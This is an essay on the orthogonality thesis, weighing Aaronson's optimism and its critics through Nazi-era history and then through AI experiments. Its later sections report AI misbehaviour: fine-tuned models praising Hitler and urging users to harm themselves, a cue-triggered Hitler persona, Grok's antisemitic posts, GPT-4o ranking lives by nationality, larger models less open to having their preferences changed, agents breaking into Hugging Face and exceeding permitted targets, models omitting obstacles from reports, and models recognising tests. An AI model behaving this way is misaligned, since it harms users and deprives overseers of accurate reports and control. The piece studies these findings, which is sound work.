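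Suppose companies build 1,000 AI systems, half of them much more intelligent than the rest, and 5 systems in each half have harmful goals. High intelligence is then compatible with harmful goals, and goals are independent of intelligence, but 99 percent of the systems are harmless. If instead all 500 of the more intelligent systems had harmful goals and none of the others did, the claim about bad goals would be true, but goals would not be independent of intelligence.

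Bostrom argues mainly for the possibility claim, that a mind's intelligence rules out hardly any goals. The name "orthogonality thesis" encourages a stronger reading, that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. Bostrom does go further in one place, writing that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This engineering prediction could be wrong even if every combination of intelligence and goals is possible.

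### Aaronson's case for optimism

In his March 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson accepts the possibility claim but rejects independence. He was spending a year at OpenAI, working to make its products safer, and friends who feared that AI would kill everyone kept asking him why he was not more frightened.

Aaronson called his first answer emotional. Fearing an alien mind because it is clever reminded him of bullies who pick on clever children, and of antisemites through the ages, and he did not want to be a bully. The comparison explains his mood, but it is not evidence about what an AI would want. A commenter pointed out that declining to build an AI is more like deciding not to have a child than attacking one. Aaronson agreed that preventing a mind from existing seems less bad than killing it, though he thought both were bad.

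His main argument can be put in three steps.

1. If goals were independent of intelligence in practice, education would only make people better at getting what they already wanted.
2. Education has also improved what people want. Aaronson credits it with widening their sympathies and leading to the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and individual rights.
3. Goals are therefore not independent of intelligence in practice.

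Aaronson allows for exceptions. The world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to other countries, had never learned how to make a bomb, and some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But Aaronson thinks it usually takes some effort to separate great intelligence from decent goals, so he proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in place of orthogonality. He argues that a machine that wanted only paperclips would have to master human moral philosophy to deceive people. He grants that the machine might never use that knowledge to question its own goal, but he denies that it would be trivial to make a machine like that.

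Aaronson writes that the Nazis with doctorates and professorships were mostly "mediocrities" who resented first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. The Allies had von Neumann, the codebreaker Alan Turing, many other great scientists, and Bertrand Russell. Aaronson calls the war "a gargantuan, civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". He thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted more intelligent and thoughtful people.

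### What the history supports

The premise about education is partly right. Germans with more schooling were less antisemitic in the American survey of 1946, and modern studies find a little less prejudice among people with higher test scores. But both tendencies are weak, and doctors joined the Nazi Party in large numbers despite their education.

Education can also improve conduct without changing anyone's final values. European courts stopped executing people for witchcraft partly because educated people stopped believing in witches. Once judges lost that false belief about who was dangerous, they did not have to become kinder to stop the executions. Learning would correct a paperclip-making machine's derived values in the same way, and the machine would make more paperclips. One commenter, Joshua Zelinsky, suggested that education might tend to make people better because of how human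 brains typically work. If he is right, Aaronson's second step can be true of humans without being true of minds in general.

The claim that Nazi scholars were second-rate is harder to defend. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark did resent the theorists who had overtaken them, but both had won Nobel Prizes. Heisenberg is an odd choice as an exception because he never joined the party. Oswald Teichmüller would be a better one. Mathematicians still use his work on the geometry of surfaces. He joined the party as a student in 1931 and in 1933 led a boycott of lectures by Edmund Landau, a Jewish professor at Göttingen. Planck disliked much of what the regime did, but he kept running Germany's leading research organisation until 1937.

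Comparing the Nazi professors with their opponents is also misleading, because the regime decided who could be on its side. The Jewish professors it dismissed could not have become Nazis whatever they thought of the doctrine. Many of the Allied scientists on Aaronson's list were Jewish or had a Jewish parent or spouse, so their absence from the German side mostly shows whom the Nazis persecuted. Many refugees wanted freedom or safety, which, as a commenter called Quill wrote, does not necessarily make someone more moral.

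The most damaging objection to the wartime test came from a commenter called Noah, who pointed out that the Soviet army did most of the fighting against Germany, and that the Soviet Union gained more from the victory than any other country, although Stalin had purged intellectuals on an enormous scale. Aaronson did not answer him. Another commenter, TGGP, attributed Germany's defeat to the size of the enemy coalition, as in the First World War.

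Some of Aaronson's examples also give his explanation little support. The atomic bomb came too late for the war in Europe. Turing's codebreaking did help, but he was British, so Britain did not have to attract him. The record does support the narrower claim that a government will lose scientists if it persecutes a group that includes many of them. A tyrant could avoid that loss by choosing other victims or by sparing the experts he needed.

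### Brilliant people with bad aims

A commenter named Tom Bouely thought orthogonality was basically correct even for people. He cited the eugenicist Francis Galton and Fritz Haber, who developed chlorine gas as a weapon in the First World War. He also mentioned the German engineers whose rockets fell on Britain in the Second World War, and who knew that concentration camp prisoners were building them.

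Aaronson replied that "the good guys had better scientists who built better weapons". But the Allies had no rocket like the German V-2, and after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both recruited people who had worked on it. More importantly, Bouely had asked about the two sides' goals, and comparing their weapons only compares their abilities. Another commenter recalled that von Neumann, one of Aaronson's Allied heroes, later argued for a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

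Aaronson also thought that education and intelligence go with the ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations, but not with kindliness, which in his experience "has no correlation whatsoever with either education or intelligence". He seems not to have noticed how much this concedes. Johann Paul Kremer, the anatomy professor at Auschwitz, lacked concern for the victims more than he lacked judgement. If such concern is independent of intelligence, as Aaronson's remark suggests, then making people like Kremer more intelligent would not have made them safe.

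The commenter Lattice argued that if intelligence does make people more moral, AI systems would give the abilities of intelligent people to people who never acquired the better goals that are supposed to come with them. A propagandist who writes badly could use an AI to write well without changing his aims. On this view, supplying intelligence separately is more dangerous if intelligence and morality are strongly linked in humans.

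### Yudkowsky on where reflection ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky also replied to the post, pointing out that all of Aaronson's evidence comes from humans, who share most of their emotions and desires and, in recent times, much of their culture. Even if learning tends to move humans in similar directions, it might not move an utterly alien mind the same way.

He allowed that a paperclip maximiser might think about its own goals, but argued that reflection has several "fixpoints", meaning sets of values that an agent still endorses after examining them. Two agents that start with slightly different values may reach different fixpoints without either making a mistake.

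A machine that expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its present goal, and only 10 if it comes to care about people instead, would keep its goal because it has to judge the change by the values it has now. A kind machine that expects to save 1,000 people if it stays kind, and only 10 if it comes to care about paperclips, would stay kind for the same reason. Bostrom calls this motive "goal-content integrity" and expects it in agents with many different final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

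Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or because it wants to become more compassionate. People often seem content to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Reflection can therefore change a person with mixed or vague goals in ways it would not change a machine with one precise goal.

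Aaronson's best answer to Yudkowsky relies on the difference between the minds that could exist and the minds that people are likely to build. He conceded that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, and said that if the thesis claims no more than that, he was "fully on board with it". He kept his claim about the likely minds, which would be learning machines like OpenAI's GPT language models. He expected them to learn about the world and about what they ought to do "as part of the same package". He doubted that such a system would pursue a single goal. ChatGPT's goal could be described as being helpful, as predicting the next piece of text, as both or as neither.

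This is a serious reply because it shifts the question from all possible minds to how companies train AI. It also makes Aaronson's history less relevant, since a claim about training needs evidence from trained systems. But a package can also contain bad values. Aaronson's later post *The Evil Vector* discusses an experiment in which training models to write insecure code also led them to praise Hitler. And a mind without a fixed goal may be no safer than one with a bad goal. One commenter mentioned the Martians in a Robert Heinlein novel, who might destroy the Earth for reasons more aesthetic than strategic.

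Aaronson was also modest about what his analogies show. In the post he put the chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent. When the commenter dankane asked why human examples should make anyone confident about AI, Aaronson answered that he was far from confident and that the examples only lowered his estimate of the danger. Dankane replied that the single example of intelligence and morality going together in humans could hardly justify 98 percent confidence. That seems right, because the example is a reason to think it less likely that intelligence and morality are independent, but it cannot support a figure as low as 2 percent without much other evidence.

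### Whether a superintelligence would discover morality

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If it is correct, a more intelligent mind might discover moral truths the way it discovers mathematical truths. Aaronson described himself as "just enough of a moral realist" to think that an AI that pursued wisdom would not turn people into paperclips.

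He took the idea surprisingly far in the comments. If a mind that understood everything concluded that he should not exist, he asked, shouldn't he want not to exist, or at least want to want it? He also rejected a romantic picture of the Warsaw ghetto uprising in which Jews heroically resisted a scientific and rational decision to kill them. He thought the process behind that decision was as far from scientific or rational as it could be.

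He was right that Nazi race theory was bad science. But in his question he assumes that someone who understood everything would know what ought to exist, which is the point in dispute. A burglar may know everything about a family, including how much they will miss their savings, and still want the money. His knowledge would give the family no reason to agree with him.

Aaronson was more cautious in his 2024 post *My podcast with Dan Faggella*. He suggested that all thriving civilisations might accept the Golden Rule (treat others as you would like to be treated), just as they all accept that 5 is prime. When a commenter took him for a convinced realist, he replied that he had never expressed confidence in moral realism and only wanted people to take the possibility seriously.

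A civilisation can thrive while applying the Golden Rule only to its own members. In his Poznań speech, Himmler told his listeners to be honest, decent and loyal to people of their own blood and to nobody else. We should expect any lasting society to have some rule like this, because people who work together need one, but the victims of genocide needed a rule that also covered outsiders.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a fuller version of the realist argument in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), which runs roughly as follows.

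1. There are objective facts about what is worth pursuing.
2. A mind vastly more intelligent than any human would discover them.
3. A fully rational mind pursues what it knows to be worth pursuing.
4. Such a mind would therefore give up making paperclips and pursue something better, such as happiness.

To support the second step, he points out that evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet gave them reasoning powers general enough to see that Future-Tuesday Indifference is irrational. He expects readers to object that some very intelligent people are psychopaths, and answers that even psychopaths care about their own suffering. He adds that the argument for caring about others is difficult, and that most people suffer from weakness of will, which a fully rational machine would not have.

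Bentham's Bulldog puts the probability of moral realism at 85 percent. He argues that even if realism is false, there is a 50 percent chance that people should act as though it were true, because otherwise nothing would matter. He therefore counts only the remaining 7.5 percent (0.15 × 0.5) against his view and raises his figure to 92.5 percent. This is a mistake, because a reason for people to act as if there were moral facts does not give a machine any moral facts to discover.

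The probability that moral facts exist should stay at 85 percent, and the other steps should then lower the argument's overall probability. If there is a 70 percent chance that a superintelligence would discover any moral facts that exist, and a 70 percent chance that discovering them would change its goals, the argument succeeds with a probability of 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 42 percent. This is close to his own conclusion, which gives the orthogonality thesis about an even chance of being true. He still puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8 percent.

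The move from knowing a moral fact to acting on it is the weakest part of the argument. Bostrom allows that some moral facts may motivate anyone who fully understands them, but he thinks an agent could plan perfectly and still lack a faculty that such understanding requires. Similarly, a colour-blind physicist can know everything about the wavelengths of light and still not see red. Bentham's Bulldog also relies on Parfit for the claim that reason requires people to care about others, although Parfit left open whether it is irrational not to care at all.

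A realist also has to explain why people disagree so much about morality. If humans are intelligent enough to see the moral facts, it is puzzling that they have defended slavery and genocide. If they are not, the facts might be very different from anything we now believe, and we might hate them. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this and writes that if it were objectively good to kill us, we should be killed. On this view, a superintelligence could be more ethical than we are and still not be safe for us.

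### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Some philosophers think that people who warn about AI have used the word "intelligence" in two senses. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) sets out the usual argument in this form.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore threatens humanity's existence.

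They accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows, because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The AI in the first premise has general intelligence like ours, only more of it, so it should be able to reflect on its goals. The second premise is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goal the machine has been given.

They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult who plays chess with a small child may notice that the point is to enjoy the game and let the child win. A chess program that considers only moves is no threat. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the world beyond the board, as the general does.

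Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. People who fear such a machine expect it to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They do not expect it to work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

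In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) concluded that the argument for AI risk survives Müller and Cannon's criticism. A good reason to agree with him is that a machine could have moral thoughts without acting on them. It would need to know that people regard killing as a violation of their rights, if only to predict that they would resist. The orthogonality thesis requires only that reflection can end with more than one set of goals, as Yudkowsky argued. It therefore doesn't have to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, although Müller and Cannon say it does.

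The Nazi leaders were general intelligences in the relevant sense. Like the army general, they gave up one plan after another, including forced emigration and deportation to Madagascar, without giving up the war against the Jews. Himmler also reflected on the goal itself and decided that the killing was a duty. His case shows that an agent can be able to reflect on a goal without being likely to abandon it. It does not show what a well-informed mind would conclude, because his reasoning rested on false beliefs.

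Müller and Cannon say the argument could be repaired by assuming either that no goal is better than any other or that an AI might see what is right but have no motive to do it. They think either assumption would need a defence, and they are right that the definition of instrumental intelligence does not provide one. They also accept that a purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. And they see some merit in the view that humanity's extinction would be the best outcome, which a superintelligent being might come to accept. Their own argument is therefore only limited comfort, even if a general intelligence would always examine its goals.

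### Patel on intelligence and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (May 2026) described a conversation in which he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided that he had actually defined power, and wrote that by that definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

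Patel thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work together, and much less from one person's cleverness. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who developed the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him could build an empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that intelligence scores are only modestly related to individual incomes but strongly related to how well countries do. He therefore expects AI to gain power mainly through automated companies that outcompete others, rather than through one machine that outthinks everyone.

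His distinction weakens arguments on both sides of the debate about the Nazis. Hitler's control of a modern state is poor evidence of his intelligence, because officials, soldiers and railway workers did what he wanted whether or not he reasoned well. The Allied victory is also poor evidence that the Allies were more intelligent, since they had far more factories and soldiers. Bostrom's definition largely avoids this problem because it concerns skill at planning rather than success. A chess player who starts without a queen may lose to a weaker opponent, so results can show which of two agents is more intelligent only if both have similar resources.

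Patel does not deny that an AI could seek power, but he argues that companies now make AI more capable by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at these tasks is not strongly correlated with power. A reader of the essay replied that this may not remain true. A politician and a physicist usually have different talents, and each needs other people's cooperation, but one AI could have both sets of talents and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that work towards the same goals. Hitler depended on the ambition, belief or obedience of officials to carry out his plans, whereas an AI that could copy itself might not need to persuade anyone.

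## What AI systems show about capability and values

An AI developer can change how a model behaves, repeat the same tests and compare the results, which nobody could do with Heydrich or Eichmann. Experiments on models can therefore address questions that the historical record leaves open, such as whether an agent keeps its abilities when its values get worse. Most of these experiments use language models, which developers train to predict human writing and then train further to be helpful and harmless.

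### Narrow training and praise for Nazi leaders

Fine-tuning gives a finished model extra training on a small set of examples. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. When asked about other subjects, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazi leaders. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions other answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money, or called for humanity's eradication. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task.

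The effect depended on the purpose of the flawed code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. A programmer helps students by writing flawed code for a security class, but betrays a customer by slipping it into the customer's program. The model may therefore have learned to imitate a certain kind of person as well as a certain kind of code. Domingues and colleagues list this among several competing explanations, and researchers have not settled which is right.

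In December 2025 Betley's group reported fine-tuning a model on facts that fitted Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and true of many people, and none named him. Afterwards the model answered as if it were Hitler, and its answers to unrelated questions became harmful too. In one version this happened only when a question contained a particular cue. The model otherwise answered normally, so it must have kept at least its everyday skills.

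These experiments give some support to Aaronson's view that language models learn facts and values as a package, because models given a few details about a character adopted much of the rest. But the packages they could adopt included Hitler's outlook.

### What happened to the models' abilities

Domingues and colleagues measured ability and bad behaviour separately, because a model that had simply broken would be a poor example of a capable agent with bad values. They took eight models that anyone can download and modify, and fine-tuned each on 13 narrow datasets. They then tested the models with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humanity, leaving out any items on the subject of the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers, and their behaviour hardly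 changed.

They scored each increase in bad answers as a share of the largest increase possible. If r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is (r′ − r)/(1 − r). For instance, if deception rose from 60 to 77 percent of answers, the score would be 0.17/0.40, or 0.425. They measured ability with science questions, mathematics problems and instruction-following tests. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

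| Model | Increase in bad behaviour (score) | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
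| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their earlier ability scores. Gemma-3-12B scored slightly higher while behaving much worse. Ministral-3-14B's behavior worsened the most, but it also lost nearly seven points of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes.

The last column complicates this picture. Qwen3-8B gave muddled answers far more often after fine-tuning, although its test scores rose a little. Domingues and colleagues counted bad behaviour only among the coherent answers, so incoherence alone does not explain the increases. But the models were less reliable agents than their test scores suggest.

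Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method could not reach most of this model's unusual internal structure, so the result does not establish that newer models have sturdier values. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once and relied on two other language models to judge the answers.

Emergent misalignment does not happen in every model. Averaged over these eight models, training on insecure code produced almost no bad answers to the eight questions that Betley's group made standard, though the score for discrimination still rose by 0.18. Other datasets have larger effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. Each model gave 1,344 answers to questions outside its training subject, of which 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent, respectively,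 were misaligned.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and more severe misalignment in larger ones (a correlation of 0.67). Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. The two results may be compatible, because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found the effect concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest model in the table has about 70 billion. The same paper also found that models usually mastered the narrow task before they began to misbehave. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 percent of task performance.

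It is also unclear how deep the change goes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training. They reproduced the effect, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. For example, models had seemed to recover their good behaviour very quickly, but this largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the answers. Behaviour that depends so heavily on such features is weak evidence of anything like a fanatic's convictions.

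### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that a few days earlier, xAI had changed Grok's instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

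xAI apologised and said it had found the cause by experimenting with the instructions. Willison (2025) quotes the lines that it blamed. They described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, and told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A report on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre adds that xAI attributed the lines to a software update "independent of the underlying language model". The update had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in other users' posts.

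If xAI was right that the instructions were to blame, Grok kept all of its general ability, because the same model wrote its ordinary posts and the ones about Hitler. But xAI had a motive to blame the instructions, since a few lines of text are easier to fix than a model. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a part as well. This seems likely, because an instruction to be blunt and engaging does not mention Hitler, so the praise for him must have come from either the posts Grok was answering or its training.

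Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". If so, it was more like a careerist official who repeats his superiors' slogans than a believer in them. Grok's posts are therefore weak evidence about whether a capable AI would pursue monstrous ends for their own sake. But they suggest that an AI without such ends can still produce Nazi propaganda if its users or its instructions lead it to.

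### Preferences in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared 23 models to find out whether values change as models become more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer. They swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

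They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each event x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

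This worked better in larger models, which were also more rational by the standards of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their preferences were more transitive. A model answering at random would have circular preferences for a quarter of all sets of three events, but in the largest models the figure was below 1 percent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, and in open-ended questions the largest chose the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

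Some of the preferences were alarming. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones. It put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o might deny preferring one nationality to another if asked directly, so the ranking appeared only when Mazeika and colleagues combined a large number of its choices. Probably no one at OpenAI had thought of ranking lives by nationality, but the ranking obviously resembles Nazi doctrine.

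The exchange rates deserve some caution. Mazeika and colleagues fitted them with a formula in which the utility of N lives is a·ln(N) + b, so going from one life saved to two is worth exactly as much as going from one million to two million. Someone who cared about the people would not choose that way, so the model may have been responding to the wording of the options more than weighing lives. A model also gives up nothing when it chooses between two sentences.

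Other results were more reassuring. As models grew more capable, most became strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, meaning power that requires physical force, though some capable models were exceptions. Aaronson would predict this sort of correlation between ability and decent preferences. But larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their strongest preferences, as one would expect from Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity. Mazeika and colleagues did not find that any model actively resisted such changes.

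### Reasoning and cooperation

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it better at mathematics and planning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares pairs of models, one with this ability and one without, in a public goods game. Each of four players either keeps some points or gives them to a common fund, which doubles them and divides them equally. A player who gives 100 points gets only 50 back, and each of the others gets 50. A player always ends up with more by keeping the points, but if all four give, each ends up with twice as many as if all had kept them. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model gave its points.

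| Developer | Without explicit reasoning | With explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o, which normally answers at once, to work through the decision in stages. With 15 stages, its cooperation rate fell from 96 to 33 percent. They then had groups of models play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by exploiting their cooperation, but GPT-4o gave less and less over the rounds, and both models earned fewer points than GPT-4o did in groups without o1.

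*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a more complicated game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, the copies could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another at their own expense. The study counted contributing 5 or fewer of 20 tokens as free-riding. None of the four ordinary models free-rode. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini free-rode 69 percent of the time and o1-preview 51 percent.

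OpenAI's o3-mini, which can reason at three levels of effort, contributed more on average as it reasoned more, rising from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 and then 12.6. But at the highest level it contributed at least 15 tokens about two thirds of the time and free-rode 30 percent of the time. It also earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each player would have received if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains the low earnings, since each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the victim.

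These results count against the idea that more reasoning reliably makes an agent more generous. They are weaker evidence that reasoning makes an agent selfish. Claude hardly changed, while DeepSeek's V3 was already uncooperative without explicit reasoning, so how a company trains its models evidently matters a great deal. Neither study told the models what to aim for, and a model that has practised on thousands of mathematics problems may treat a game with payoffs as another one, where the textbook answer is to keep the points. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o's own list of steps ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", and the model then reasoned well about the goal that list had set.

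Cooperation is not always a virtue. Two officials competing for promotion by deporting Jews would have killed fewer people if they had cooperated to do as little as possible. But the staff of a killing centre also had to cooperate, and more public spirit among them would have made things worse. A public goods game measures players' concern for their own group, not for anyone the group might harm.

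Reasoning can also improve a model's conduct when developers train for that. In 2024 OpenAI trained some of its reasoning models to recall the company's written safety rules and think about them before answering, and reported that this made them follow the rules better. The models in both sets of games date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors are far more capable.

### Newer models in safety tests

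Evidence from the newest systems is also mixed. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and the much more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions.

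This is a large improvement, and greater ability may have contributed to it. A model that better understands what its users want can avoid some harm that a less capable model would cause by accident. But OpenAI says it worked on both alignment and capability in developing Astra, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it already knew about and had good reason to correct.

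The next models were even more capable but did not show the same improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported better results in coding, computer use and professional work, while scores on most alignment tests were about the same as GPT-6 Astra's. The models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

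The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that even equal scores are bad news, because tests become more misleading as models improve, while the situations in which people use the models become more demanding. One of his reasons is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2 percent. If its successor recognises 90 percent, the measured rate falls to 1 percent, though its conduct outside tests has not improved. Eichmann's performance at his trial was misleading for a similar reason, since he knew he was being judged.

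### Values that come from training

These models cannot show what intelligence does to values when nothing else interferes, because their values come largely from human writing and from companies' deliberate efforts to make them behave well. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger, but they suspect this happens because the models learned from much the same texts. If so, the models may also share those texts' mistakes, and their agreement is not good evidence that intelligent minds converge on the truth.

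Companies also tend to spend more on safety training for the models they expect to be most capable. If each unit of safety training added 10 points to a model's score for good conduct and intelligence added nothing, a small model given 2 units would score 20 and a large model given 6 would score 60. Someone who compared only the models' intelligence and conduct could wrongly conclude that intelligence had made the large model behave better.

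The fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem because they compare a model with the same model before fine-tuning. They show that training can make a model's conduct much worse while leaving most of its measured ability intact. This supports the possibility claim in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, at least for models of this kind and for conduct in tests. The models may not have final values in the sense that Himmler had them, since praising Hitler in answer to a question is very different from working for years to achieve his aims.

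Testing Aaronson's view would require the opposite experiment, in which researchers raise a model's intelligence without changing what it learns about values. The comparisons of reasoning models come closest, but companies produce these models through further training, which can teach new habits as well as new skills. Even a perfectly controlled experiment would start from a model trained on what people have written about right and wrong, including Himmler's speeches and the judgments against his men. Some Go programs avoid this problem by learning only from games against themselves. But they have no information about people, so it makes little sense to ask whether getting better at Go has improved their values.
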